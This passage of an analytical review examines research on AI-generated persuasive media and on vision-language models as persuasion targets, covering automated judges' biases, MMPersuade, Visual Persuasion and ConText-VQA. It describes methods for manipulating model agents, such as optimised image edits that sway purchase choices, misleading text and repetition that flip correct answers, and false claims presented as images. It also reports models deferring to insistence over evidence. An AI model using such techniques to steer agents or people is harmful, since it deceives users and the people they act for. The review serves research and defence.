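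Park and Kim kept 2% of PVP's images, and Lee and colleagues kept 7% of the AI-generated ones. This was sensible, because a model can't be marked wrong on a question with no agreed answer. But the images they removed include those that move some people but not others, which are the ones that matter for personalised persuasion. Even after filtering, an image's label can still hide a minority view. Another of Lee and colleagues' examples, with scores of 4, 9, 5 and 3, is labelled "unpersuasive", although one of its four viewers found it very persuasive.

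Park and Kim also discarded 2,227 images that all four viewers had rated in the middle of the scale. Most campaigns probably have to choose between competent but unremarkable posters, and a judge that can separate a 1 from a 9 may not help separate a 5 from a 6. The remaining 562 images also cover topics unevenly. Safety awareness makes up 11% of them and online etiquette about 1%, although the two topics had roughly equal shares of PVP.

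GPT-5's accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when Park and Kim extended the test to include more contested images. The larger set contained 4,531 images with at least slight agreement and still excluded ties. They also found little evidence that viewers' personalities changed the effect of the visual factors, but they tested this on images chosen because four different people had agreed about them, where personality was least likely to make a difference.

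### Preferences about who is in the picture

A judge could also respond to the race or gender of the people in an image. Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025), in *The Face of Persuasion*, generated advertisements and edited them so that only the race or gender of the main character changed. They then asked models which of two versions was more persuasive, showing each pair in both orders.

A judge with no preference among the six racial groups would choose each about 16.7% of the time. GPT-4o chose the version with a white person 27.4% of the time, QwenVL 22.0% and InternVL 18.5%. If each group was compared with every other equally often, the white version won about 82% of its comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and about 55% when InternVL was. In one case InternVL preferred the white woman because she looked "more elegant". On gender, GPT-4o chose women in 55% of comparisons and men in 33%, while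 QwenVL chose men in 60%.

Some of the racial preference may come from how the images were made. Aghazadeh and Kovashka created the other versions by asking an image model to replace the white person, so only the white version was unedited. If editing made the pictures slightly worse, a judge with no racial preference would still have favoured the original. When they gave judges written descriptions instead of pictures, the judges chose the white person less often than people from most other groups. But the published percentages for those judges add up to well under 100, so they aren't enough to determine whether editing explains some of the preference.

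The experiment had no human ratings of the paired images either, so we can't tell whether the judges were wrong about viewers. Real audiences have preferences about race and gender, and a judge that predicted those preferences accurately would reproduce them. Either way, an image generator that drew more white people would get higher marks from GPT-4o, and a developer who trained a generator on those marks would push it toward drawing more white people.

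### Checks before using an automated judge

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator agrees only moderately with people, but defend it as a consistent way to compare systems. This defense has some merit, because benchmarks usually compare averages over thousands of images, and random errors mostly cancel out in an average. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If a judge gives high scores to any image that contains the key object, a generator that always draws the object will win even if its images are dull.

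The judge should therefore first be able to rank different images for the same message, on messages and viewers it was not trained on. Researchers should report that result alongside simple baselines, such as a program that always gives the same answer, and how well one viewer's rating predicts another's. Overall accuracy alone can hide a bias like GPT-5's towards answering yes.

The test set should include the images viewers disagreed about, with every rating kept. For these images, a model can estimate the share of viewers each would persuade, since a single yes or no can't represent the disagreement. Researchers can then compare the estimates with the ratings.

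Swapping tests can find preferences that don't show up in an average. Researchers should reverse the order of each pair, and change the race and gender of the people shown, with edits of equal quality in every version. Ideally, people from the intended audience would rate the same pairs, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a preference is only the judge's or one the audience shares.

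Finally, people need to rate a sample of the images that the judge will score. A judge that works on PVP's pictures may fail on images from a newer generator, particularly one trained to score well with that judge. Collecting a few hundred ratings for each new generator would cost far less than rating every image, and would show whether the judge's scores still match people's.

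## How well do models make persuasive images and videos?

Few researchers collect such ratings when they test what models can produce. Some use an automated judge, and those who use human raters ask them quite different questions.

To turn "Do not smoke" into a poster for a particular audience, a system needs an argument, such as the harm that smoking does to a smoker's family, and a scene that conveys it, such as a man coughing while his daughter watches. It has to render the scene without distracting errors, such as a hand with six fingers. The poster also has to suit its audience, since a smoker without children may not care about this scene. A low score for the finished poster doesn't show which of these the system got wrong.

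### Finding a visual concept

Image generators are good at drawing what a prompt describes, but an advertiser often starts with only a message. In *CAP* (2024), Aghazadeh and Kovashka used messages from the advertising collection by Hussain and colleagues, such as "I should drink Gatorade because it would help me win". A generator given this message directly drew a bottle and two cans. When the researchers had a language model first expand the message into a detailed description of an advertisement, the generator drew an athlete running with the bottle and included a slogan.

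In one combination of models, this extra step raised the persuasiveness score by 10% for commercial advertisements and 43% for public service advertisements. The larger gain for public service advertisements makes sense because, unlike an advertisement for a drink, a message about human rights gives the image generator no specific object to draw.

To check whether a picture conveys its message, Aghazadeh and Kovashka have a VLM describe it and a specially trained language model infer the message from the description. They then measure how similar the inferred action and reason are to the intended ones:

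alignment = (action similarity + 4 × reason similarity) / 5

If the picture of the bottle and cans scores 0.9 for the action (drink Gatorade) and 0.2 for the reason (it would help me win), its alignment is (0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or 0.34. The reason gets four times the weight because this weighting agreed better with human annotators than equal weights did (0.68 compared with 0.51).

To measure persuasiveness, a language model reads the description and scores the image from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. Three are whether the image suits the target audience, shows how the product benefits the customer, and makes the right kind of appeal. The other four are how detailed it is, how original it is, how well it helps viewers imagine something they have never experienced, and how well it connects unrelated things. The final score is the average divided by 5. This score agreed with human judgements much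 better than a language model's direct answer did. But detailed prompts tend to produce detailed images, so part of the gain from expanding the message may come from richer pictures rather than more convincing ones.

### Scoring descriptions instead of pictures

Kim and colleagues tested how well models plan persuasive images, without having them generate the images. Each model received a PVP message and a profile of a viewer's values, and described an image in at most ten sentences. The researchers used descriptions to measure the idea separately from the quality of an image generator, and because their best evaluator takes descriptions as input. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA3-8B, a small model they had trained on PVP images with ratings above 8. The evaluator then predicted how the viewer would rate each description from 0 to 10.

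The averages were 4.45 for GPT-4o, 4.59 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.77 for the trained model, with standard deviations between 2.30 and 2.41. The trained model averaged 0.32 points higher than GPT-4o, about 13% of a standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen description from the trained model would score higher than one from GPT-4o about 54% of the time.

Only the trained model's average exceeds 4.65, the average human rating of PVP's existing images. But the models' averages come from an automated evaluator, which can score everything too high or too low. A fair comparison would need the same evaluator's scores for the existing images.

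Even the small lead may come from the design of the test. The evaluator, like the generator, is LLaMA3-8B trained on PVP, so both learned from the same ratings. If the few people who rated pictures with sunsets happened to be generous, the evaluator would learn to score sunsets highly, and the generator, which trained only on highly rated images, would learn to put them in its descriptions. Its scores would rise even if sunsets did nothing for anyone else. The generator had also trained on well-rated images for the same messages that appeared in the test, an advantage that GPT-4o lacked. No human rated the new descriptions, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain with real viewers.

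Scoring text descriptions could also reward words that a viewer of the finished picture wouldn't see. For the message "Do not watch TV while studying", GPT-4o described a tidy desk beside a switched-off television, with photographs on the wall "embodying the values of benevolence and accomplishment". The evaluator receives that phrase together with the viewer's score for benevolence, so it could reward the matching word, while a person looking at the picture would see only photographs. The test also doesn't show whether tailoring the description to the viewer's profile helped, because all three models received the profile.

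Kim and colleagues examined 116 of the trained model's descriptions that scored 2 or less. The most common fault was failing to convey the message, followed by misunderstanding the viewer's values. But they identified these faults by having a GPT model sort the evaluator's reasons into categories, so the analysis would miss any weakness the evaluator missed.

### Vivid images that lose the message

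Advertisers often try to make viewers imagine a physical sensation, for example by surrounding a drink with ice cubes. *Sense it with your eyes* (Aghazadeh, Malakouti and Kovashka, 2026) tested whether image generators can do this while still conveying a message. Each generator received an advertising message and one of 96 sensations, such as "freezing cold". Automated scores measured the strength of the sensation, along with alignment and persuasiveness as defined in *CAP*.

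The researchers also built a system, SAGA, which revises an image repeatedly. One agent (a model with a set role) proposes edits, another turns them into a prompt for an image editor, and a third checks whether the result is free of visual errors, has a clear message and evokes a strong enough sensation. The table shows the scores for SAGA, DALL-E 3 and Flux, the image generator that SAGA starts from.

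| System | Input | Alignment | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | Message | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Flux | Message and sensation | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| DALL-E 3 | Message and sensation | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| SAGA | Message | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SAGA | Message and sensation | 0.49 | 0.62 |

When Flux also had to evoke a sensation, its images conveyed the message less well but scored slightly higher for persuasiveness. SAGA improved both scores. It reached 0.61 for persuasiveness without a sensation in the input, so most of its gain on that score came from the revision.

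As the sensation grew stronger, alignment scores for several systems rose and then fell, while persuasiveness scores generally kept rising. One image for Five chewing gum, for example, evoked intense cold but failed to convey that viewers should buy the gum. Real advertisements were more restrained, with an average sensation score of 0.83, compared with at least 0.96 for every generator.

Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that evoking sensations generally makes images more persuasive. That may be true up to a point, but an image that has lost its message seems unlikely to persuade anyone to act on it. If viewers of a gum advertisement see only ice, they might want cold water instead of gum. A likelier explanation for the result is that the persuasiveness score rises with detail and imagination, which a vivid image can have even if viewers can't tell what it advertises. The sensation score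 agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.80 on real advertisements and 0.68 on generated ones, but people who agree that an image looks cold may still not want the gum.

### Persuasive videos

A video gives a system more ways to fail, since it needs a script, a sequence of shots, a voice and music. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogenPVG*, built a system that receives a topic and a stance and works through four stages:

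1. It chooses about three arguments, searches the web for evidence and writes the reasoning.
2. It divides the material into chapters and shots, and gives each chapter an emotion.
3. It generates an opening image for each shot, animates it, and adds a voice-over and music.
4. It adds on-screen text, and captions with the important words highlighted.

At each stage, GPT-5.4 produces a draft, GPT-4o criticises it, and GPT-5.4 revises it. The criteria come from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people are persuaded either by thinking an argument through or by surface cues such as mood and ease of understanding. The first stage covers the argument, and the other three cover the cues. Making a video costs about $2.21 and takes about 34 minutes.

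Xiao and colleagues took 36 messages from PVP and had each system make one video for and one against each message, for a total of 72 videos per system. Thirty-six native Chinese speakers judged the videos, which were in Chinese. They compared CogenPVG's videos with those of five other systems and chose the more persuasive one. They also rated their agreement with the video's stance from 1 to 5, and the last column shows the average increase in agreement.

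| System | CogenPVG won | Tie | CogenPVG lost | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-StoryAgent (narrated stories) | 63.6% | 14.3% | 22.1% | 0.24 |
| Anim-Director (animation) | 78.8% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 0.13 |
| VideoGen (stock footage) | 68.8% | 11.8% | 19.4% | 0.26 |
| DirectPVG (no argument stage or critics) | 54.1% | 26.4% | 19.5% | 0.35 |
| AutoPVG (one agent does everything) | 49.3% | 28.5% | 22.2% | 0.44 |
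| CogenPVG | – | – | – | 0.60 |

The first two systems are designed for storytelling, so beating them at persuasion is an easy test. Anim-Director's video in favour of buying a used car left out the comparison with new cars and only recommended buying a car you like. The stripped-down versions are better comparisons, and CogenPVG still won more than twice as often as it lost against each. None of the competing videos came from a human producer.

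A shift of 0.60 is equivalent to three in five viewers moving up one step and the rest not changing their answer. But Xiao and colleagues describe no control group, and people asked for their view before and after a persuasive video can guess what result the researchers want. Some of them might have moved just as far after reading a plain sentence instead.

This problem should affect all six systems about equally, so the differences between them are more informative than the shifts. Each system's average comes from about 144 ratings. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.12. CogenPVG's lead of 0.16 over AutoPVG could then easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.48 over Anim-Director is too large to be easily explained that way.

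The researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play a viewer with an assigned starting opinion. When it started at "strongly disagree", CogenPVG's videos moved it by 3.27 points on average, most of the way to "strongly agree". It moved at least a full point from every starting point below 5, so Gemini seems far easier to persuade than the human viewers were.

Another experiment removed critics to find out whether the argument or the presentation mattered more. People rated the full system's videos 3.76 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The rating fell to 3.42 without the critic of the argument and to 3.17 without the critics of the presentation. Without any critics it was 3.57, higher than with either kind alone. Xiao and colleagues infer that argument and presentation have to be in balance. But the experiment covered only 36 topics and the differences are small, so this ordering could also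 be noise.

### AI and human advertisements side by side

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared complete AI-made advertisements with human-made ones. Each of 800 people in the United States saw two advertisements for a phone called Xphone, one from each source, and chose the one they preferred. Both advertisements in a pair used the same principle of persuasion. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote the text of the AI version, and the image generator Midjourney made the picture.

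Overall, 59.1% chose the AI advertisement over the human one. The AI version got 63.0% when the principle was expert authority, 62.5% for popularity and 59.5% for a rational appeal. For scarcity ("limited time only"), it got 51.5%, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

With 800 people, the margin of error on the overall figure is only about 3.4 percentage points, but that doesn't account for the choice of advertisements. Each principle had a single pair, so a different set of four AI and four human advertisements could have reversed the result. One of the researchers also picked the AI versions from several candidates, so the experiment tested AI with some human help. Meguellati and colleagues argue that the result is a lower bound because the person choosing had no training in advertising, but even an amateur can throw out bad drafts.

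A forced preference is also different from a change in attitude. People had to pick one advertisement even if neither made them want the phone. A hundred people with no intention of buying an Xphone before or after seeing the advertisements could still split 59 to 41 because one picture had nicer colours. Those who chose the AI version did often mention its colours and tone. Both advertisements might also have raised interest in the phone considerably and by the same amount, which a forced choice would not show.

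After choosing, people guessed which advertisement was AI-made, and 58.4% were right. Of those who guessed right, 50.3% had chosen the AI advertisement, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. Meguellati and colleagues describe this gap as a penalty for detected AI content, and say that AI still won because 50.3% is higher than 40.9%. But 40.9% is the share of the whole sample that chose the human advertisement. People who guessed right split almost evenly, with 235 choosing the AI advertisement and 232 the human one. The gap may also not be a penalty, because the question about AI came last, and people who disliked an advertisement may have been readier to call it AI-made.

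An earlier experiment by the same researchers tested whether ads work better when tailored to the viewer's personality, but it tailored only the text. They showed 400 people the same picture of a phone with a line written by GPT-3.5 or by a human, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. With GPT-3.5's openness line, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people. The tailoring may have worked, or people high in openness may be keener on any new phone because they like new things. The lines aimed at neurotic people did no better with them than with others.

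### What the designs leave open

| Test | What the AI makes | Who judges | Outcome | Human-made baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Descriptions of images | A model trained on PVP | Predicted rating, 0 to 10 | None |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Advertising images | Automated scores | Sensation, alignment and persuasiveness | Real advertisements, for strength of sensation |
| Xiao and colleagues | Narrated videos | 36 people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Which video is more persuasive, and change in agreement from 1 to 5 | None |
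| Meguellati and colleagues | Advertisements with text and image | 800 people | Forced choice between two | Four advertisements |

The human judgments in the last two tests are reasonable evidence that current systems can make persuasive material that people like, and that planning the argument and the presentation helps. It is still unknown how much this material changes people's minds compared with a professional's work, because the study with human competitors measured only preference.

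Researchers could also do more to find out whether a system is weak at devising concepts or at rendering them. They could have a model and a human designer each write a concept for the same message, then render both with the same image generator, so that any difference in viewers' responses comes from the concept. A photographer could then photograph the model's concept to show how much the rendering matters.

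## What do tests show when the audience is another model?

An AI agent can compare hotel listings and book one for a traveler. If the agent looks at the photographs, hotels have a reason to make ones that persuade it. Several benchmarks therefore make a VLM the persuadee and measure how easily it gives in. Researchers can also use model persuadees as a cheap substitute for human participants, but this use requires more evidence because a picture that sways a model may not sway a person.

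### How MMPersuade builds its messages

The benchmark MMPersuade contains 450 scenarios, 150 in each of three contexts. In commercial scenarios, the persuader tries to get the persuadee to buy or sign up for something. In subjective and behavioural scenarios, it tries to change an opinion or a habit, for example in politics or health. In adversarial scenarios, it argues for a false claim. Qiu and colleagues took the 300 scenarios in the first two contexts from DailyPersuasion, a collection of conversations that GPT-4 wrote, and the 150 adversarial scenarios from Farm, a set of conversations about factual questions.

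Both sources contain only text. Qiu and colleagues added pictures in six steps:

1. They sorted each conversation into one of the three contexts.
2. They labelled each of the persuader's messages with a strategy. For commercial and subjective scenarios they used the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation, authority, liking and scarcity. For misinformation they used Aristotle's appeals to logic, credibility and emotion.
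3. GPT-4o designed an image or video for each message and wrote some text to introduce it into the conversation.
4. They refined each design into a detailed prompt.
5. Generators such as gpt-image and Veo 3 made the images and videos.
6. GPT-4o and human annotators checked the results.

This produced 62,160 images, five for each prompt, and 4,756 eight-second videos. The images and videos include photographs, memes, infographics, advertising posters, news segments, and imitation screenshots of online discussions. On a scale from 0 to 2, annotators gave them 1.93 for matching the prompt and 1.57 for realism.

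Each persuadee receives a message as text only, text with a caption, or text with the image or video itself. Qiu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout.

### When does a model count as convinced?

In the commercial and subjective scenarios, the persuadee plays a character with a background and goals, and the conversation runs for six turns. After each turn, GPT-4o reads the conversation and scores the persuadee's agreement from 1 to 5. To check GPT-4o's scores, three people labelled 104 replies. Their majority labels correlated with the scores at 0.87, although the people agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42).

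The misinformation scenarios use a different measure. The researchers first check that the persuadee knows the correct answer to a factual question, then run ten turns of persuasion. Along the way they ask the question again, but keep it out of the conversation history so that the persuadee doesn't see it later. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The researchers record the probability the persuadee gives to the false answer, rather than relying on what it writes.

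To combine the speed and strength of conviction in one number, Qiu and colleagues introduce PDCG, or Persuasion Discounted Cumulative Gain:

PDCG = discount(T) × P, or 0 if the persuadee is never convinced

T is the turn at which the persuadee is first convinced. P is either the agreement score at that turn divided by 5, or the probability the model gives to the persuader's preferred answer. The discount has a linear version, 1/T, and a gentler logarithmic version, 1/log₂(T + 1).

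Suppose a persuadee is first convinced at turn 3, with an agreement score of 4. P is 4/5, or 0.8. The linear discount is 1/3, which gives a PDCG of 0.27. The logarithmic discount is 1/log₂(4), or 1/2, which gives 0.40. If the persuadee had been convinced at turn 1 with the same score, both versions would have given 0.8. Full agreement at turn 6 would score 0.17 on the linear version and 0.36 on the logarithmic one.

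Very different behaviour can produce the same average PDCG. A linear average of 0.2 could mean that the first message fully convinced one persuadee in five and the rest were never convinced, or that all of them held out until turn 5 and then agreed completely. The first case would be much more worrying for someone who lets an agent shop for them if sellers usually get only one chance to make their pitch.

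### What the images added

The table shows average PDCG with the linear discount. The misinformation columns use answer probabilities instead of agreement scores, so they aren't on quite the same scale as the commercial ones.

| Persuadee | Commercial: text only | Commercial: captions | Commercial: images or video | Misinformation: text only | Misinformation: images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
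| GPT-4.1 | 0.205 | 0.318 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.053 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.073 | 0.150 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.228 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.208 | 0.241 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.331 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.243 | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.096 | 0.273 |

Every model scored higher with images or video than with text alone, including in the subjective scenarios. In the commercial scenarios, captions produced between a third and two-thirds of the gain, depending on the model.

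GPT-4.1's commercial score more than doubled mostly because it was convinced sooner, not because it gave in twice as often. Comparing its scores under the two discounts gives a rough idea of the timing, because the logarithmic score exceeds the linear one by more when conviction comes later. The two scores would be equal if every conviction came at turn 1, but the logarithmic score would be about 1.3 times the linear one at turn 2 and 1.5 times at turn 3. GPT-4.1's logarithmic score was 1.6 times its linear score with text only (0.330 and 0.205) and 1.2 times with images or video (0.540 and 0.436), so its typical conviction seems to have moved from between turns 3 and 4 to about turn 2. Without the discount, its average strength of conviction, counting failures as zero, was roughly 0.7 with text and 0.85 with images. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation suggests that the timing barely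 changed but the average strength doubled, from about 0.25 to just over 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that images increase persuasion especially for misinformation. Averaged over the six models, the misinformation score rose proportionally more, from 0.09 to 0.22, while the commercial score rose from 0.18 to 0.32. But the absolute gains are almost equal, and the two contexts use different measures, so the comparison is weak evidence that images increase persuasion more for misinformation.

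Qiu and colleagues also varied how stubborn the characters were by adding a line to the persuadee's profile saying that it had a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of favouring its initial option. Scores fell as the percentage rose, and the researchers report a smaller drop with images. Again, this is true only in relative terms. Going from 30% to 90% cut the average score by 39% with text only and by 25% with images, but both scores fell by about 0.10 points. The test also partly measures how well a model follows its profile, because the added line tells the model how its character is likely to behave.

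In the misinformation scenarios, images raised the average score for appeals to credibility from 0.078 to 0.125 and for appeals to logic from 0.083 to 0.116. They made almost no difference to appeals to emotion (0.076 and 0.078). This fits the idea that VLMs treat a picture as evidence for a claim, though GPT-4o may also have designed weaker pictures for the emotional appeals.

### A test of susceptibility

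In MMPersuade, the persuader is a fixed set of messages, so it can't answer an objection or drop an argument that isn't working. The scores therefore measure how susceptible each persuadee is, not which model would persuade best. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed messages make the conversations less realistic and that an adaptive persuader might do better.

A fixed set of messages makes it fair to compare persuadees, but the comparison between text and images has other problems. GPT-4o wrote text to introduce each picture, so the wording can change along with the picture. The pictures can also contain extra arguments. If a seller's message says that customers love a blender, and the image is a screenshot of six people explaining why, the persuadee has also received six testimonials. A caption that mentions "positive reviews" leaves out most of their content. Researchers could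 put every word and figure from the image into the text-only version. If the gap between text and images closed, the extra information would explain it.

Another concern is that GPT-4o designed the pictures, judged the agreement and was itself a persuadee. It scored as the most susceptible model with images or video in both contexts where it judged, but as the least susceptible in the misinformation scenarios, where the researchers used answer probabilities instead. As judge, GPT-4o may have overestimated the agreement in its own replies. Or OpenAI may have trained it to be firm about facts and agreeable about purchases, which would produce the same pattern.

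One check suggests that the judge's overall count was about right. For commercial characters with a 50% preference, Qiu and colleagues measured conviction using both the judge and the answer probabilities. The judge classed 80.8% of conversations as convinced, compared with 81.3% using the probabilities. The probabilities showed conviction earlier, at turn 2.8 on average compared with 3.2. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models change their implicit beliefs before they agree openly, as people sometimes do. A simpler explanation is that the two measures use different thresholds, so one registers the same gradual change sooner. The totals pool all the models, so the judge could still be biased towards GPT-4o.

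The persuadee's instructions had a large effect. In the main commercial experiment, each model played a character. In a follow-up, three models acted as a user's assistant. A strict assistant had to follow the user's stated preference, while a flexible one could change its recommendation if it was given stronger counterarguments. The table shows how much higher each model's PDCG was with images or video than with text only.

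| Persuadee | Character | Strict assistant | Flexible assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.148 | −0.014 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.135 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

With the strict instructions, the advantage of images disappeared for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. An agent that books hotels works for a user, so the assistant results are a better guide to how it would behave than the headline figures. They are only partly reassuring, because images kept most of their advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and text could still persuade a strict assistant even if images don't.

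### From verbal agreement to function calls

The revised version of the paper, retitled *Seeing is Believing?*, instead measures persuasion by the persuadee's function calls, which are structured commands that other software can carry out, such as one that places an order. This is a better test for agents, because an agent spends its user's money only when it places an order, whether or not it says it was persuaded.

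In the revised paper, images and videos again persuaded the six VLMs more than text did. Realistic pictures and ones that looked like community posts worked best in commercial scenarios, while other formats worked best in adversarial ones. According to the paper, safeguards that work on misinformation in text can be less effective when it is presented as an image.

The newer version also reports that more capable models resist ordinary persuasion better but are more susceptible to adversarial messages with images. The first version doesn't show this pattern for Gemini, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower misinformation score with images (0.193) than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.228). The newer result may therefore depend on which models the researchers compared or on the switch to function calls.

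### Edited pictures that win the choice

An agent choosing a hotel may simply compare two photographs, without hearing any argument. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such choices in four categories: products, houses, hotels and job candidates. It used 100 starting images per category.

The researchers gave an image editor a simple instruction, such as to make the picture more appealing while keeping the product the same. They then asked a VLM to choose between two images, showing each pair in both orders. This one edit raised the probability that a VLM would choose an image by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and more than doubled it in several settings.

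Cherep and colleagues then improved the edits automatically. In the most successful of their three methods, three AI judges vote between two versions of a picture. A model uses their comments to rewrite the editing instructions for the losing version, and the judges vote again with the new version until the votes are about even. This method and one of the others often added another 0.1 to 0.3. All the judges were Gemini 3 Flash, but the resulting pictures also worked on VLMs from other companies, so these models seem to share many of their visual preferences.

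It is harder to say whether the VLMs made a mistake, because many edits changed more than the lighting or the background. They gave hotels luxury furniture, houses richer gardens and job candidates formal business clothes. Choosing a hotel because its listing shows better furniture is reasonable, and the error is in the picture, which shows furniture the hotel doesn't have. Cherep and colleagues accept that some edits might rationally make an option more attractive. The shift of 0.2 to 0.4 therefore combines sensitivity to presentation with sensible responses to false information. A test that changed only the lighting and camera angle could separate the two effects.

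Unlike MMPersuade, the study also tested persuasion on 154 people. Edits intended to make a model choose an image also made people more likely to choose it. People chose the original images about 30% of the time, images with the simple edit 56% to 62% of the time, and the fully optimised images 62% to 68% of the time.

Models and people no longer agreed when choosing between different optimised images. Qwen-3-VL chose images from the best method 77% of the time and images from the weakest 13%. Other models had weaker preferences, but all nine ranked the same method last by a wide margin. People chose images from the three methods 52%, 51% and 48% of the time, differences well within chance. The study was too small to detect slight human preferences, but it would probably have detected one anywhere near as strong as Qwen's. So a VLM could help a researcher tell an attractive picture from a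 plain one, but people may not share its strong preference between two attractive pictures.

Cherep and colleagues also tried a defence in which a model evens out the irrelevant visual differences between two pictures before the VLM chooses. Repeating this three times reduced the advantage of the edited images but didn't remove it. The VLMs also switched their choice more often when the order of the pictures changed, as we would expect if the pictures had become harder to tell apart.

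### When text overrides the picture

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* that text can also outweigh images, although the results above might suggest that VLMs rely more on pictures than on words. Their benchmark, ConText-VQA, begins with multiple-choice questions about photographs. From an initial 2,000, they kept the 920 that all eleven of their VLMs answered correctly. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write text arguing for a wrong answer.

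In one photograph, the highest bird is in flight. The misleading message claims that it is sitting, citing its folded wings and the lack of motion blur. The messages used four strategies: simple repetition, a logical argument, a claim of expertise, and emotional language. After one misleading message, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The benchmark contains only questions that every model could answer, so the questions' difficulty can't explain much of the drop.

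| VLM | Average | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 26.4 |
| InternVL-3-8B | 64.7 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 |

The figures are percentages of questions that each model still answered correctly, for five of the eleven models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models are particularly weak against repetition, which is true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted repetition far better than arguments, and GPT-4o-mini was about equally susceptible to every tactic.

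GPT-4o kept its answer 80% of the time against a logical argument but only 26% of the time against insistence without an argument, which is odd if persuasion depends on good reasons. It may have been deferring to the user instead of reconsidering the photograph. A control in which the user insists on something absurd would help to distinguish the two, because agreement would show that the test was measuring obedience.

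Zhang and colleagues examined the confidence of one model, InternVL-3-8B, which often gave the wrong answer with high confidence after four rounds. But that confidence depends on the whole conversation, including the user's insistence, so it doesn't show whether the model changed its belief or deferred to the user.

Adding a warning to look carefully at the image to the models' instructions raised average accuracy by 4 to 9 points for the four commercial models. GPT-4o-mini gained most against repetition, where its accuracy rose from 17% to 33%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and required answers in a strict format, so models that could reason first might have resisted persuasion better.

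In MMPersuade, the picture supports the speaker's claim, and the persuadee gives in sooner or more often. Many persuadees in ConText-VQA give in even though the picture refutes the claim. These results are compatible, and both could come from a general tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The role-prompt experiment fits this explanation, since pictures stopped helping to persuade GPT-4o once it was instructed to follow the user's preference. If the explanation is right, adding pictures to a persuadee's input doesn't reliably protect it from false text.

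### The same persuader can succeed or fail

Two text-only studies show how much a persuasion score depends on who is being persuaded. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, argue that earlier benchmarks gave model persuadees too few reasons to resist. Suppose two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person but gives the second no reason to come. A model whose profile says only "finds camping exhausting" might be persuaded by either a better tent or an offer to share the work.

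The benchmark has 1,000 detailed characters, five for each of 200 factual topics. Each character has experiences that explain what they believe and what might change their mind. A persuasion attempt succeeds only if the character explicitly accepts the conclusion with no remaining conditions. With a DeepSeek model in every role, the best persuasion method succeeded 37% of the time. The same method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three older benchmarks.

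DailyPersuasion, one of those three, supplied two-thirds of MMPersuade's scenarios. Qiu and colleagues wrote their own persuadee prompts, so the success rate doesn't carry over directly. But a character whose resistance is only a stated percentage is closer to the thin profiles that Zhuang and colleagues criticise than to a person whose resistance comes from experience, such as camping in wet tents.

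We can't attribute the gap between 37% and 89% to the characters alone, because each benchmark used its own rule for success. In *A Thousand Faces*, a character that says "I'd come if someone else cooked" counts as a failure because its condition is unmet, while a looser rule might count it as a success. Testing all four sets of characters under one rule would show how much of the gap remains.

There is also no human success rate to compare these figures with. Three computer science students, who didn't know which benchmark each conversation came from, rated the new characters higher than those of one older benchmark for having recognisable personal reasons (6.62 against 5.91 out of 7). These ratings are good evidence that the new characters read as more lifelike, but they don't show that real people would refuse 63% of the time, so the benchmark could be too hard.

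Zhuang and colleagues then kept the DeepSeek persuader and the method the same, but changed the model that played the character and judged the outcome. The success rate was 49% with GPT-5 nano and 10% with Qwen3.6-35B. Since the same model did both, we can't tell whether Qwen played more stubborn characters or judged the outcomes more strictly. But the three persuasion methods ranked in the same order with all three models. A benchmark like this can therefore help show which method is better, even if its percentages mean little on their own.

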